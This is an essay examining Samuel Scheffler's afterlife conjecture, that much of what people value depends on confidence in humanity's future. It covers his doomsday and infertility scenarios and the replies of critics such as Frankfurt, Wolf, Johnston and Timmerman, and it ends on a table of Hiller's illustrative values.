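# Scheffler's afterlife conjecture: how what we value depends on humanity's future

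## The two scenarios and the conjecture

The afterlife conjecture is a claim in moral philosophy about how much of what people value depends on their confidence that humanity will go on. Roughly, if people learned that humanity was about to die out, they would lose confidence in many of the things they now care about, even if nobody's own life would be shortened. Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, proposed it in *The Afterlife* (2012), two Tanner Lectures on Human Values at the University of California, Berkeley.

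Scheffler published the lectures a year later in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), with comments by the philosophers Harry Frankfurt, Niko Kolodny, Seana Shiffrin and Susan Wolf, and his reply at the end. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book also contains a third lecture, on death and immortality, which he had given in Chicago the year before the two Berkeley lectures.

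Scheffler uses "the afterlife", without qualification, to mean the collective afterlife, the continued life of other human beings after one's own death. He does not believe in a personal afterlife, the survival of an individual as a conscious being after biological death, and he admits that his title is a bit of a tease. Most people take the collective afterlife for granted and so rarely think about what it does for them.

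Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, identifies two forerunners of the idea. The political thinker Hans Morgenthau argued in a 1961 editorial that people give their lives meaning by leaving works to a humanity that outlasts them, and that a nuclear war would make this impossible. The existentialist Simone de Beauvoir argued that a person's projects keep their meaning only if other people can take them up.

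### Valuing, and who "we" are

On Scheffler's account, valuing something takes more than believing it is valuable. A person can believe that Byzantine chant is valuable and never give it another thought. Someone who values it is also emotionally vulnerable to how it fares, glad when a choir revives it and sorry when a manuscript burns. They see these emotions as fitting and treat facts about the chant as reasons to act. So when something loses value in a person's eyes, the change can be in their belief, their emotions or the reasons they see for acting, and the conjecture covers all of these.

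Scheffler writes throughout about "our" attitudes, meaning his own and those of whoever shares them, however many people that turns out to be. In the first instance, he includes only people who expect no personal afterlife, which leaves out a large part of the world's population. He borrows this approach from the philosopher David Lewis, who treated judgments of value as claims to make as broadly as one can get away with and to retreat from when challenged. Scheffler is ready to retreat sooner than Lewis was. Defining "we" this way makes the conjecture hard to refute by counterexample, since anyone who would react differently falls outside the group. How much the conjecture matters therefore depends on how common the attitudes are, and to establish that, he relies on his audience to recognise the attitudes as their own.

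### The doomsday scenario

If you knew that you would live a normal lifespan but that a giant asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death, how would this knowledge affect the rest of your life?

Scheffler concedes that his description of the case lacks detail. He does not say how you came to know, or whether anyone else does, and people's guesses about how they would react are unreliable and impossible to check. The missing details can matter a good deal. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, points out that if everyone knew, most people might stop going to work, the economy might collapse and people might turn to violence to get food. Your life would then go badly for reasons of no philosophical interest. Timmerman therefore stipulates that this does not happen and that people go on meeting their obligations, which makes the thought experiment much more useful.

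Even so, few people would probably say that the collision is of no importance to them because it comes after their death and does not hasten it. Scheffler rejects the reply that what bothers people is only their present distress at picturing the collision, since they would have nothing to be distressed about if it did not already matter to them.

A project can become less important to someone in several ways. They may see weaker reasons to pursue it, or none. They may lose their emotional investment in it, so that they are no longer pleased by success or frustrated by failure. They may also become less confident that it is worth doing at all.

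Cancer research is the main example. A cure may be decades off, and the best work done today may be only a step towards it, so the asteroid makes it much less likely that a cure will ever be found. The good of a cure also lies in the suffering it prevents among a great many people over a long time. A researcher who found one next week would help only those who fell ill before the collision. Scheffler thinks a project is vulnerable if its success is distant or if its benefits are spread over many later people, and cancer research has both features. Much of science and medicine has at least one, as do political activism, the reform of institutions and the protection of the environment. In the newspaper article *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, Scheffler adds the engineer who makes bridges safer in earthquakes and the carpenter who cares about building things to last. Having children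 is probably vulnerable too, since any child would die no later than thirty days after the parent.

Scheffler grants that it makes no sense to pursue a goal that you know cannot be reached, so the researcher's decision to stop may seem trivial. He says the surprise is that the asteroid would put people off when their own deaths do not, since they cheerfully work for goals that they expect others to reach only after they themselves are dead.

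### What the reactions are supposed to show

Scheffler infers three features of human valuing from the doomsday scenario. First, people care about more than their own experiences, or they would be indifferent to what happens after they die. Second, they care about more than whether the best consequences come about. The destruction of the earth would end all joy, love and creativity, but it would also end torture, genocide and pain, and hardly anyone would weigh the good against the bad before deciding whether to be dismayed. Third, people want the things they value to last, which Scheffler calls conservatism. He sees "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it preserved.

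Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, accepts that people have reason to hope humanity survives them, but argues that these features are less closely tied to that hope than Scheffler supposes. For example, someone who thinks that only what conscious beings feel has value can still be horrified by doomsday, out of sympathy with the last generation, who will watch their projects fail, grieve for one another and lose the good years they would have had. So the reaction shows only that people care about experiences besides their own, which is a much weaker result than showing that they value things other than experiences.

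This explanation depends heavily on the asteroid cutting lives short. Timmerman offers a version that does not. A person who believes that only experiences are good may regret that the world will contain far fewer good ones than everyone had reason to expect, and this regret makes sense even if no one dies early.

Cholbi allows that people first react to extinction without weighing consequences. But suppose the population were collapsing because the environment was, and we could keep humanity going only by creating people whose lives would be barely worth living. Everyone would agree that the misery of those people has to count in the decision, so weighing outcomes comes in once there is a decision to make. Timmerman adds that people may be assuming, without checking, that the good in future lives outweighs the bad. This seems right, and it greatly weakens the inference from people's first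 reaction to the theory of value they hold. People are also horrified by an earthquake before they weigh its consequences, and that is no evidence about which theory they hold.

Conservatism holds up better, but it still has problems. Cholbi observes that childhood may be a valuable stage of life even though it would be misguided to want to remain a child forever. The connection is more secure in the other direction, since someone who wants to preserve something presumably values it. But even the wish to preserve may just be a wish for more of a good thing in the world, with no special attachment to carrying the past forward.

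Cholbi also notes the cautious original wording, in which the reactions "support", "suggest" or "highlight" the features but do not entail them. On this reading, the objection weakens a piece of evidence about the nature of valuing but not the conjecture itself, which people with quite different theories of value could accept.

### From the asteroid to infertility

The doomsday scenario has a more serious defect as a test. Everyone you love who is still alive thirty days after your death will die suddenly, most of them too young. That alone would horrify you, even if the rest of humanity were unharmed, so the horror by itself does not show that anyone cares about humanity in general.

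Scheffler thinks more than grief is involved here. People who expect friends and family to outlive them can picture the future as a place where they would still be at home, "more like a party one had to leave early" than a room full of strangers. He calls this a personalised relation to the future. People can also have it through membership of a nation or a religious community, but the asteroid destroys it. Cholbi doubts that everybody wants such a relation. Some people, as the philosopher Galen Strawson describes them, do not experience themselves as selves that stretch into the past and future. They could still hope that humanity survives, because the world would be better for it.

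The cancer researcher's work loses its point whoever her friends are, which gives some reason to think that love of particular people is not the whole explanation. Scheffler takes a cleaner case from *The Children of Men*, P. D. James's 1992 novel set in 2021, more than twenty-five years after the last recorded human birth. In his infertility scenario, no more children can be born, everyone alive lives a normal lifespan, and humanity ends with the last of them. If the prospect still appals people, they cannot be mourning the premature deaths of those they love, and there are no identifiable victims to mourn instead.

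James imagines a world sunk in apathy. Her narrator, the Oxford don Theo Faron, describes a universal boredom that spread like a disease, with lassitude, depression and constant headaches. The government opens pornography shops to keep up an interest in sex, in case fertility returns. Faron still tries to enjoy books, music, food and wine, but pleasure comes rarely and feels much like pain when it does. Scheffler claims no special authority for the novel, except that James thought hard about the subject and had to make the result believable.

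Even as fiction, the novel may not support the lesson Scheffler draws. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, points out that society in the novel breaks down partly through ordinary self-interest, as people hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them in old age. In the film, a child is born at the end and the factions go on fighting, which suggests that the missing future was not the main cause of the trouble. Scheffler had anticipated the worry about old age, if not the point about the plot. He finds it incredible that people would view the end of humanity calmly even if robots could care for the last generation in comfort. Most readers will probably share this intuition, but the novel no longer adds much support for it.

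The infertility scenario also involves losses other than the end of humanity. Many people want children and have planned their lives around them, and Timmerman stresses how much they would suffer. Teachers and paediatricians would lose their work. As Scheffler acknowledges, people's communities and traditions would also die out sooner than expected. So neither scenario perfectly isolates the end of humanity. They are stronger together, because early deaths cannot explain the reaction to infertility, and childlessness cannot explain much of the reaction to the asteroid.

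Johansson (2015), in *The Importance of a Good Ending*, questions whether the doomsday scenario supports the claim that the afterlife matters greatly to us, and suggests that Scheffler has underestimated how much a good ending matters. Destruction by an asteroid is a very bad ending. If people want the things they care about to end well, whenever they end, then part of their dismay may be about how humanity ends, and may reveal little about how long they need it to last. This complication may apply to both scenarios.

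I think the infertility scenario answers this only in part. It removes the violence, but an ending can be bad without being violent.

A population that ages and shrinks until the last person dies alone also ends badly, and some would call that ending worse than the asteroid. Switching scenarios therefore does little to resolve Johansson's doubt.

Most people accept that humanity will end some day, and few have grounds for thinking that it will end well, yet the prospect of a bad ending disturbs people's work only when it is near, not when it is a million years away. The telling case would be an ending that was near but good, in which the last generation lived in comfort and brought what it could to a fitting close. Cancer research aimed at a distant cure would still lose most of its point, because the patients it was meant to help would never exist. It is much less obvious that a composer's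 or a monk's work would lose its point too.

### The activities at risk, and the conjecture itself

Scheffler distinguishes several kinds of activity that the end of humanity would threaten. Some aim at a goal that extinction would put out of reach, such as curing cancer or making buildings earthquake-proof. Others depend on an audience. A novelist or a historian usually writes with readers in mind, often imagined and often future ones, and may see little point in continuing if there will soon be no one left to read the work.

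Many activities exist partly to keep a practice or a set of values going. Altshuler mentions rabbinical study, stamp collecting and Cajun cooking, and observes that people who take up a hobby for fun and stick with it tend to start caring whether anyone will carry it on. A closely related group of activities aims to help a particular people, nation or community survive and flourish. Scheffler regards the line between the two groups as somewhat artificial, because a tradition needs a community to sustain it, and shared values usually hold a community together.

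A disputed fifth kind consists of enjoying nature, art and music, gaining knowledge, and the pleasures of food, drink and sex. These seem rewarding at once, whatever happens later. Earlier in the same lecture, Scheffler named comfort and pleasure as the pursuits that doomsday would be least likely to affect, but James's novel makes him less sure. He argues that we think of such things as parts of a good life, and that we may tacitly assume a whole human life has a place in a chain of generations. Without that chain, we cannot be confident that reading *The Catcher in the Rye* or eating an excellent meal would be as rewarding. He expects some people to find this implausible, and in his newspaper essay he says only that such activities might be less fulfilling and tinged with sadness.

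The argument does not need the fifth kind, but it applies much less widely without it. Timmerman thinks most people choose their careers and hobbies with living people in mind, not mainly to benefit later generations. If that is so, and if people would still enjoy the immediate pleasures, the prospect of extinction would badly affect researchers, activists and guardians of traditions but leave many other lives much the same.

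The conjecture is worded so as to avoid settling this.

Scheffler says that people in an infertile world "would lose confidence in the value of many sorts of activities", "cease to see reason to engage in many familiar sorts of pursuits" and become "emotionally detached from many of those activities and pursuits". These changes correspond to the belief, the reasons and the emotions that make up valuing. Scheffler says "many" without specifying the exact range.

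Scheffler finds the afterlife conjecture plausible and hopes his audience will too, but he does not claim to have proved it. He stipulates that it is true to see what follows, so everything he concludes from it is conditional on that stipulation. The conjecture is a prediction about how people would react, and it leaves open whether they would be right to react that way.

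## Would our activities really lose their value?

Even if the afterlife conjecture is right, and people facing the end of humanity would stop caring about much of what they do now, they might be making a mistake. A person in a deep depression also loses confidence in their work, but we don't take this as evidence that the work has become worthless.

### Three kinds of dependence

In his second lecture, Scheffler distinguishes three claims. Attitudinal dependence is the claim that things matter to us only if, or only to the extent that, we are confident that humanity will survive. Evaluative dependence is the claim that things are valuable only if humanity will actually survive. Justificatory dependence is the claim that we have good reason to attach importance to things only if humanity will actually survive. The attitudinal claim is about psychology and could be true even if everyone were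 confused about value.

Scheffler thinks that we tacitly accept all three, and he uses an imaginary drug to show it. The drug makes people falsely believe that humanity has a future. Someone in the infertile world who has lost confidence in their work is about to take it. If the work needed only their confidence to be valuable, they should expect it to become valuable again once the drug takes effect. Scheffler thinks they would expect only to believe that it was valuable. So they must already think that its value depends on whether humanity really survives.

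He then imagines an all-powerful being who offers to make things matter to us again, either by restoring humanity's future together with our justified belief in it, or by giving us the drug. He assumes we would not find these offers equally good. On the drug, we would care about our activities without having a good reason to.

The choice between the offers is weaker evidence than it looks. A pianist who thought a sonata just as valuable in a dying world would turn down the drug too, because almost anyone would rather humanity really survived and most people dislike being deceived. The simpler version avoids this problem, but it works only on people who have already lost confidence in what they do.

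The conjecture predicts our attitudes, so it directly supports only attitudinal dependence. At most, it indirectly supports the idea that we believe the other two claims, and Scheffler says those beliefs could be false. The philosopher Mark Johnston, who reviewed the book in Boston Review, suspects that Scheffler holds these beliefs himself, since Scheffler so often treats the loss of confidence as a reasonable response to the facts.

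Scheffler is confident that people who knew humanity was dying out would be right to give up on curing cancer or securing the future of a community, but he is unsure about other activities. Suppose a historian has planned some research on Bulgarian military history but no longer sees the point of it after learning that humanity is dying out. He may be mistaken, and the research may be as valuable as ever. Or he may have discovered that its value always depended, more than he had realised, on its place in a continuing human history. Scheffler sees some appeal in both descriptions but is tempted by the second.

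Which of them fits depends on whether the historian can point to a reason. Scheffler notes that a mineral deficiency could also make us lose confidence in our pursuits, but it would only cause the loss, whereas extinction would strike us as a reason for it. The cancer researcher can give a reason, since the patients she hoped to help will never exist. The historian has more trouble giving one, because a true account of a Bulgarian campaign would be no less true, and people in the infertile world would have decades to read it.

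### What would go on mattering

Scheffler allows several exceptions. People in an infertile world would still want severe pain to stop, and stopping it would matter just as much. Friendship would also keep much of its importance, and might gain some as a source of comfort. He is less sure how particular friendships would fare, because friends' other interests usually help keep a friendship going, and both friends might have lost theirs.

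The collective afterlife itself is another exception. If it stopped mattering to people once they knew it would not exist, they would have nothing to be upset about. So its importance cannot depend on whether it will exist or on anyone's confidence that it will.

Games are an odder case. A Monopoly player may care a lot about putting a hotel on a square while knowing that it has no importance outside the game. Learning that humanity is dying out would not make this aim pointless, because it already was. Scheffler still doubts that people would go on playing as before. Games may appeal partly as relief from things that matter, and people might not want that relief if little seemed to matter. Or they might play for lack of anything better, as people in P. D. James's novel lavish attention on dolls and pets.

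These exceptions fit badly with Scheffler's broadest claim, that if humanity had no future, the idea of anything mattering would lose its "secure place in our conceptual repertoire". People who nursed the sick, loved their friends and grieved for humanity would still be using that idea every day.

### Would the loss of confidence be a mistake?

Harry Frankfurt, commenting on the lectures, argues that Scheffler underestimates how much we value for its own sake. According to the reading notes *Comments to Death and the Afterlife* (2014), he gives music and friendship as examples, and thinks a scientist could happily look for a cure that would never help any future person. He also thinks losing the future might even do some good, by making people attend to what is valuable in the work itself. Altshuler quotes Frankfurt's remark in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* that making a painting, a quartet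 or a novel "may be enormously satisfying to the artist" even if nobody will be left to admire it after the thirty days.

Altshuler replies that valuing a thing differs from valuing the work of making more of it. Someone may think philosophy worthwhile but see no point in writing any. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, knowing that the island will be submerged soon after his death. Altshuler suspects that most of us, in his place, would not write the response to Scheffler, because we write for an audience and achievement is in an important sense incomplete without one.

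The island is a poor test, though, because it removes living readers as well as future ones. According to the same reading notes, Frankfurt thinks we need other people, now or later, to be aware of us in some way. Altshuler answers that approval has to continue over time, or we could not tell good work from a fad. That is a reason for a writer to want later readers, but it hardly makes the book worthless without them. His point about motivation also falls short of what Scheffler needs. A philosopher who finds the work interesting but cannot bring himself to do it shows only attitudinal dependence.

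Susan Wolf concedes more to Scheffler, agreeing that confidence in humanity's future greatly shapes how we understand our activities. She does not expect people in the doomsday scenario to be happy, but she thinks they could still have meaningful lives. As *Comments to Death and the Afterlife* summarises her argument, many artists and scholars hope only to make a small contribution to their own generation, so they could carry on, and caring for other people would be as meaningful as before.

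Scheffler can accept most of this, since he already makes an exception for personal relationships. He is concerned with value-laden lives, in which people engage wholeheartedly in a full range of activities, and a life spent comforting others might be meaningful but much narrower. Still, Wolf seems right about care, because comforting someone benefits them just as much even if no one will be alive a century later.

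The infertility scenario can even be used to argue against evaluative dependence. People would probably come to value different things, and perhaps they should, but they would not run out of things to value. Altshuler notes that protecting the African rhino from humans would be pointless if an asteroid were about to destroy the planet, but could become more urgent if humans were dying out and the rhino could outlive them. The last few people would certainly be lonely, but that would show that they needed company, which is different from needing posterity. Scheffler's best answer is that he claimed only that "many" activities would lose their value in people's eyes, which protects the conjecture but makes it much less alarming.

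### The ice sculpture and the replacement projects

Timmerman tries to isolate what the future adds to a project. It can add people who benefit, and he agrees that cancer research loses most of its value without them. On Scheffler's view, it can also add value by carrying on the tradition to which the project belongs. To test this, Timmerman imagines Alice, an artist hired to carve an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. She knows from the start that the sculpture will melt by dawn, that nobody may photograph or film it, and that the guests will not discuss it with anyone else.

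While carving a sculpture, Alice learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will still see the sculpture that night and enjoy it exactly as much as she expected. If its value depended partly on later generations of sculptors, she should now think it less valuable. Timmerman finds this reaction misguided, though he allows that reasonable people may have other intuitions.

Scheffler could reply that the guests would not enjoy it as much, because news of extinction would spoil the evening. But that changes the example, and it concerns how they would feel. A better reply would be that a sculpture made to melt is unusual. Most sculptors want their work to last, and a historian writes partly so that others can build on the results. So the example works well for concerts, meals and nursing, but it barely affects the case of the Bulgarian historian.

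Timmerman then argues that a person's life can keep its overall value even when one of her projects loses some. Suppose the infertility makes a young cancer researcher's work worth less than she expected, and so lowers the total value of her life. If she makes up the difference by doing something else, extinction has not been bad for her overall. He thinks most people could find such replacements, and many of them never worked mainly for future generations.

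Some valuable activities would be new. More people would need therapists, for example, and more couples might adopt. People could also stop making sacrifices for their descendants and use up the earth's resources for their own comfort, although Timmerman admits that this would add to their well-being but not necessarily to the meaning of their lives. His main example of a valuable activity is relieving global poverty. More than a billion people live in extreme poverty, by his figures, and someone with a moderate income to spare could save hundreds of lives by giving to the most effective charities. By contrast, if a cancer researcher leaves her job, someone about as good will probably take it.

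Timmerman acknowledges that his argument applies only if people have many years ahead of them when they learn that humanity will end, and if society holds together. He also grants that opportunities would shrink along with the population. Scheffler has also doubted that people would take up other projects of comparable meaning. Timmerman answers that his claim is about what people ought to do, whether or not they would do it. A harder problem is that the good of saving a child depends on the life the child goes on to have. If Scheffler were right that people in an infertile world could barely lead value-laden lives, saving them would do less good too. Timmerman's argument would then assume part of its conclusion, though not all of it, since a child who escapes malaria is better off in almost any world.

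Compensation also leaves evaluative dependence standing for the projects that people abandon. The claim is only that other projects can fill the gap.

Timmerman thinks the prospect would still be so upsetting because it can be fitting to lament something even when it leaves nobody worse off. One reason, an impartial one, is that the world will contain much less good than we had grounds to expect. He imagines learning that a black hole will swallow a distant planet just before it produces intelligent life that would have thrived for hundreds of millions of years. Some sadness would be appropriate, though no existing person would have lost anything.

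The other, more personal reason is that people can reasonably mourn the goods they had planned their lives around, such as children, even if other goods replace them. Timmerman borrows a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a twenty-year-old with a fatal disease can take a cure that erases all their memories and transforms their values. The sixty years that follow would be better than their current life, yet they could still dread the treatment.

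This part of his argument is the most useful for assessing the conjecture. If horror can be appropriate even when our activities keep all their value, then the horror most people feel at the infertility scenario is weak evidence for evaluative dependence.

### Alvy Singer's homework

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the young Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because he has read that the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The family doctor assures him that this is billions of years off. Scheffler thinks the scene is funny because the end is so remote, and that Alvy might have a point if the universe were going to end soon after his death. But humanity will certainly end at some time. If an imminent end would undermine the value of homework, why does a distant one not do the same?

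Scheffler replies that we need humanity to survive for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after our deaths, not forever. He is not sure that we have a reason for drawing the line there. He guesses that we do not know how to think about billions of years, because we judge importance on a far smaller scale.

This may well explain why people stay calm, but it does not show that they are right to. If we are untroubled only because we cannot grasp such large numbers, a clearer thinker might agree with Alvy. In his reply to the commentators, Scheffler admits he has no solution to the problem.

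Wolf uses the case against Scheffler. She assumes that people are rational, so there should be a reason why we react differently to a near end of humanity and a distant one. If no one can find that reason, and Alvy is plainly wrong to give up his homework, then perhaps people in the doomsday scenario would be wrong to give up their activities.

### Working backwards from the last generation

Johnston's Boston Review essay gives a more formal version of the worry. He first asks what sort of future we need. Humanity might survive as Mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy, or as docile food for aliens, and he finds these prospects at least as demoralising as extinction. So anyone moved by Scheffler's examples should apparently accept the stronger claim that people can live value-laden lives only if some later people do too.

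On the strong claim, the last generation does not live value-laden lives, because no one comes after it. The generation before has only that last generation as its future, so its members do not live value-laden lives either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, back to the first human beings. Only an endless series of generations could prevent this result. Johnston therefore compares the strong claim to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud in which the organiser pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. He heard an everyday version of the claim at a dinner party, where a mother said that nobody can flourish unless their children do. Since the last people will have no children, her claim would imply that nobody has ever flourished.

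The argument is decisive against the strong claim, unless one accepts that no human life has ever been value-laden. Scheffler's weaker claim requires only that humanity have a future. The last generation does not meet this condition, but the generation before it does, because people come after it, regardless of how well those people live. The reasoning therefore stops after one step. If Scheffler requires, say, ten further generations, then the last ten do not meet the condition and all earlier ones do.

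Johnston doubts that one can hold the weaker claim without the strong one, since a worthless future seems as demoralising as none. In his reply at the end of the book, Scheffler had already allowed that things might be different if our successors were thoroughly depraved. This moves him some way towards the strong claim, but he can still stop short of it as long as he does not hold that our lives can be value-laden only if later lives are too.

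Partial dependence is a safer position. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, suggests that the value of one generation's lives depends only partly on the value of the next generation's. If so, extinction affects earlier generations less. Suppose each generation has one unit of value of its own, plus half of whatever the next generation has. The last generation has 1 unit, the one before it 1.5, the one before that 1.75, and the total approaches 2. Ten generations before the last, the total is less than a thousandth of a unit short of 2. If each generation had no value of its own and got all its value from the next, the total would be zero all the way back, which is Johnston's result.

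This also gives Scheffler the reason he lacked for treating near and distant extinction differently, but how bad near extinction would be depends on what fraction of the next generation's value each generation takes. If that fraction were nine-tenths instead of half, the last generation would have only a tenth of the value an endless series would give it, and people ten generations earlier would still fall short by nearly a third. Scheffler's critics can accept partial dependence and say that the fraction is small.

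Kauppinen (2014) argues in *Flourishing and Finitude* that many activities have less point without a realistic prospect of making a positive difference to later people, by helping them, being appreciated by them or handing on a tradition. Each activity has what he calls a meaning horizon, beyond which further generations do not give it more point. Cancer research, for example, may have as much point if it benefits 100 generations as if it benefits 101, and Kauppinen would live no differently if he learned that humanity would end in 3,000 years.

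The horizon alone would not stop Johnston's argument, because the generations within it might still have to flourish. But people can help others who do not flourish. The second-to-last generation can help the last, however bleak the last generation's lives are, so its efforts have some point.

To show that mere survival is not enough, Kauppinen imagines a catastrophe that destroys every trace of human activity and kills everyone except a few babies. Friendly animals raise them, and their descendants build a flourishing civilisation with no link to ours. He thinks we would be justified in finding this about as demoralising as doomsday. Many people would probably find it much less demoralising, and anyone who does must care about humanity's survival for more than the chance to influence its future.

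Kauppinen does not explain why making a lasting difference should matter so much. Without an explanation, it is hard to see why making a difference to one's contemporaries would not matter nearly as much, which was Wolf's point about care.

Johnston rejects even the weaker claim, because he thinks many things we already have are valuable whatever happens later. He counts eating, moving, talking with friends, raising children and telling stories among them, and he thinks joy is a proper response to them. Scheffler can answer that most people who feel this joy take humanity's future for granted, so we can't tell from it how much joy would survive without that assumption. That is a fair point about feelings, but anyone who thinks a shared meal is worth less in a dying world should be able to say what is missing from it. Scheffler offers only his speculation that a life gets its shape from its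 place in a chain of generations.

Kauppinen finds something shallow and even desperate in settling for present enjoyment, and compares it to what Tolstoy called licking the honey while we can. But Johnston's examples also include helping people in distress and finding a reasonable way to live together. The last generation would have plenty of opportunities for both, at least until very few people were left.

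## Do future strangers matter more to us than our own survival?

Scheffler argues that, in some respects, the existence of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival and that of everyone we love. He considers this perhaps the most striking implication of his conjecture, and he admits in his newspaper essay that it may seem astonishing. Someone could accept that our activities depend on humanity's future and still reject this conclusion, because it makes a further claim about which of two things we care about matters more.

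The argument has three premises:

1. Everyone now alive will die before very long, and we do not treat this as a catastrophe.
2. In the infertility scenario, everyone now alive also dies at the usual age. The only difference is that no new people come into existence.
3. We would treat the infertility scenario as a catastrophe.

So, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

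Scheffler supports the first premise by pointing out that world leaders hold no crisis meetings about the coming death of everyone alive, and that nobody lists it among the world's major problems. Many people are terrified of dying, but few of them conclude that their work is not worth doing. The inevitability of death can't explain this calm, since extinction is just as inevitable in the infertile world and people there despair.

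Perhaps people's expectations explain the difference. We grow up knowing that we will die, whereas most people in the infertile world learn only later that humanity will die out. Scheffler agrees that learning this would be a shock, as it would be to discover in middle age that one was not immortal. But he thinks people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would be no better off, because they would lack confidence in their activities from the start. He offers little support for this guess. Such people would have chosen their pursuits knowing that humanity was ending, and few would have trained for research that takes a century.

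Another objection is that infertility would mean the end of society, which ordinary deaths do not. Scheffler seems right to reply that this only redescribes the case. The end of society would not shorten anyone's life, and it would happen only because there were no new people.

One selfish explanation for the dismay is that people worry about their own old age. If nobody will look after the youngest people when they are old, they may be less willing to support their own elders, and the harm would spread to each older generation in turn. Scheffler's imagined caregiver robots would remove this worry but, he thinks, not the dismay.

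### More dependent or more motivated?

"Matters more" could mean that we would try harder to save humanity than to save ourselves, or that we rely more on humanity's survival than on our own to keep finding things important. Scheffler mainly defends the second claim. He says that if it surprises us, this is less because we have overlooked our altruism than because we have overestimated our self-sufficiency. We also tend to make the wrong comparison. We know how we react to our own mortality but have never had to face humanity's extinction, so we compare a familiar terror with the loss of something we take for granted.

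Scheffler also argues that we are sometimes motivated to put humanity's survival ahead of our own. Suppose you could either die sooner and have humanity survive long after you, or live longer but spend your remaining years alone because everyone else dies at once. Scheffler would choose without hesitation to die sooner, and he suspects many others would too.

However, the choice is badly confounded, because living longer would require the deaths of everyone now on earth, and ordinary decency towards them is enough to rule it out. Scheffler does not attribute his preference to altruism. His main reason is that almost nothing would matter in a world without other people, and he would rather die with everyone else than live on alone.

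He takes this to show the limits of our individualism, which he distinguishes from the limits of our egoism. Egoism concerns how strong self-interest is compared with other motives. Our individualism is limited because even people with solitary pursuits value things against a background of ongoing human life. But a preference for death over solitude, like the loneliness of the last survivors, shows only that we need company.

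Niko Kolodny, the book's editor, suggested a variant that removes the solitude. You can die sooner and have humanity survive, or live to old age and have humanity perish when you do. As Scheffler notes, people who choose to die sooner in this case cannot be trying to avoid living alone. But they might be thinking of everyone who would otherwise die with them. The case would isolate concern for future people only if humanity ended through infertility, so that yours was the only life at risk of being cut short. It is far from obvious that most people would then give up twenty years of life.

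### Is the concern really for other people?

According to Johnston's Boston Review essay, Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt object to talk of limits to our egoism, arguing that the reasons Scheffler has uncovered are self-regarding. If extinction would leave me unable to value my own life's activities, then I have a selfish reason to hope it does not happen. Johnston adds that this reason might cover only a few generations after my death, so from a purely selfish point of view, horrible global warming would be acceptable if it came later.

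Scheffler replies that little depends on the word "egoism", because if the comparative claim is true, we are still psychologically vulnerable to the fate of our species, apart from our attachments to particular people. The reply is reasonable but concedes something, since a person can be vulnerable to something without caring about it for its own sake.

In an old story, Abraham Lincoln stops his coach to rescue some struggling pigs, then says he did it selfishly, because leaving them would have bothered him all day. Hiller recounts that the philosopher Joel Feinberg replied that leaving the pigs would not have bothered Lincoln unless he already cared about them. The same reasoning applies to Scheffler's conjecture, because extinction would hardly demoralise people who did not care whether humanity went on.

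Hiller thinks the Lincoln story leaves out too much to settle the matter. Lincoln might have told his driver to avoid struggling animals in future, or gladly taken a pill to get rid of the feeling. So a good test would be whether people facing extinction would take a pill that made them stop minding it, without deceiving them about anything. Those who refused would show that they endorse their concern for humanity and want more than relief from distress.

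Frankfurt also doubts that the wish for humanity to continue is altruistic. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he suggests that the wish may be little more than a product of natural selection. Scheffler had already answered a similar point about the wish for descendants, arguing that an evolutionary explanation of parental love does not show that it isn't love.

### Conditions and comparisons

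Johnston's more basic objection is that we can't simply compare a background condition with the things we care about directly, because its importance comes from what it makes possible. Nobody could value anything without the Big Bang, but it would be absurd to conclude that the Big Bang matters more to us than our friends do.

Scheffler had considered a version of this objection involving oxygen. Part of his answer is that the mineral deficiency, unlike humanity's extinction, would give us no reason to care less about our pursuits. He adds that humanity's survival also matters to us in its own right. This answers the Big Bang example but shows only that humanity's future has some importance of its own. A pianist may love her piano, be unable to play without it, and have a reason to cancel her concerts if she loses it, without the piano mattering more to her than the music.

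Johnston therefore asks how much future strangers matter to us apart from what they make possible. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, defends Scheffler's ranking by arguing that we have reason to care so much about humanity's fate because we are attached to humanity, not because of what we contribute to it. This would explain why people whose work does nothing for posterity might still be appalled by extinction. But we are attached to our families too, and we can't tell from attachment alone which bond is stronger.

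Johnston offers another explanation of why we are calm about death and horrified by extinction. We love people as mortals, whose lives have a familiar length. The death of an old friend is a loss, but we always knew the friendship would end that way. We have no such idea of how long humanity should last, so its imminent end is a different kind of catastrophe. This fits how people ordinarily grieve, since the death of a child devastates them in a way that the death of a ninety-year-old usually does not. If Johnston is right, the contrast reflects how long we expect people and humanity to last, and doesn't show which matters more to us.

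Johnston's remaining objection is that the comparison is not even-handed. James's novel depicts extinction vividly, but we only infer that everyone we love will die. He proposes a fairer choice, in which everyone you care about is in a prison that will be bombed in an hour. You can either let them die, and humanity will survive, or save them, and a doomsday device will wipe out humanity once they have all died natural deaths. Many parents would probably save their children, whatever they thought they ought to do.

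Even this version has a flaw, because future people would vastly outnumber your friends, so a little benevolence towards each future person could add up to outweigh your concern for your friends. Johnston therefore imagines that you belong to an infertile tribe that makes up half of humanity. If the tribe dies now, the other half will restore the population within four generations, and humanity will last for another three. Saving the tribe means giving up those extra generations. Johnston does not know what he would do, and he suspects that people would give answers that flatter them. He concludes that thought experiments become unreliable at about the point where the cases are properly matched.

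### The missing case

In the infertility scenario, everyone now alive dies and nobody replaces them. People regard that combination as a catastrophe, but Hiller objects that their reaction to both losses together cannot show which loss is worse.

He explains this with a trek across a desert. A traveller carries a dozen apples and a dozen oranges and has no water. It would be best to eat all the fruit, and either kind alone is enough to survive on, but without any fruit the traveller dies. Hiller assigns illustrative values to the outcomes and does the same for the human case:

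| What we have | Desert trek | Human case |
|---|---|---|
| Both goods | Apples and oranges: 110 | Present people live on indefinitely and new generations come: 11,000 |
| One good lost | Oranges only: 100 | New generations come, as in the actual world: 10,000 |
| Both goods lost | No fruit: 0 | Infertility scenario: 100 |
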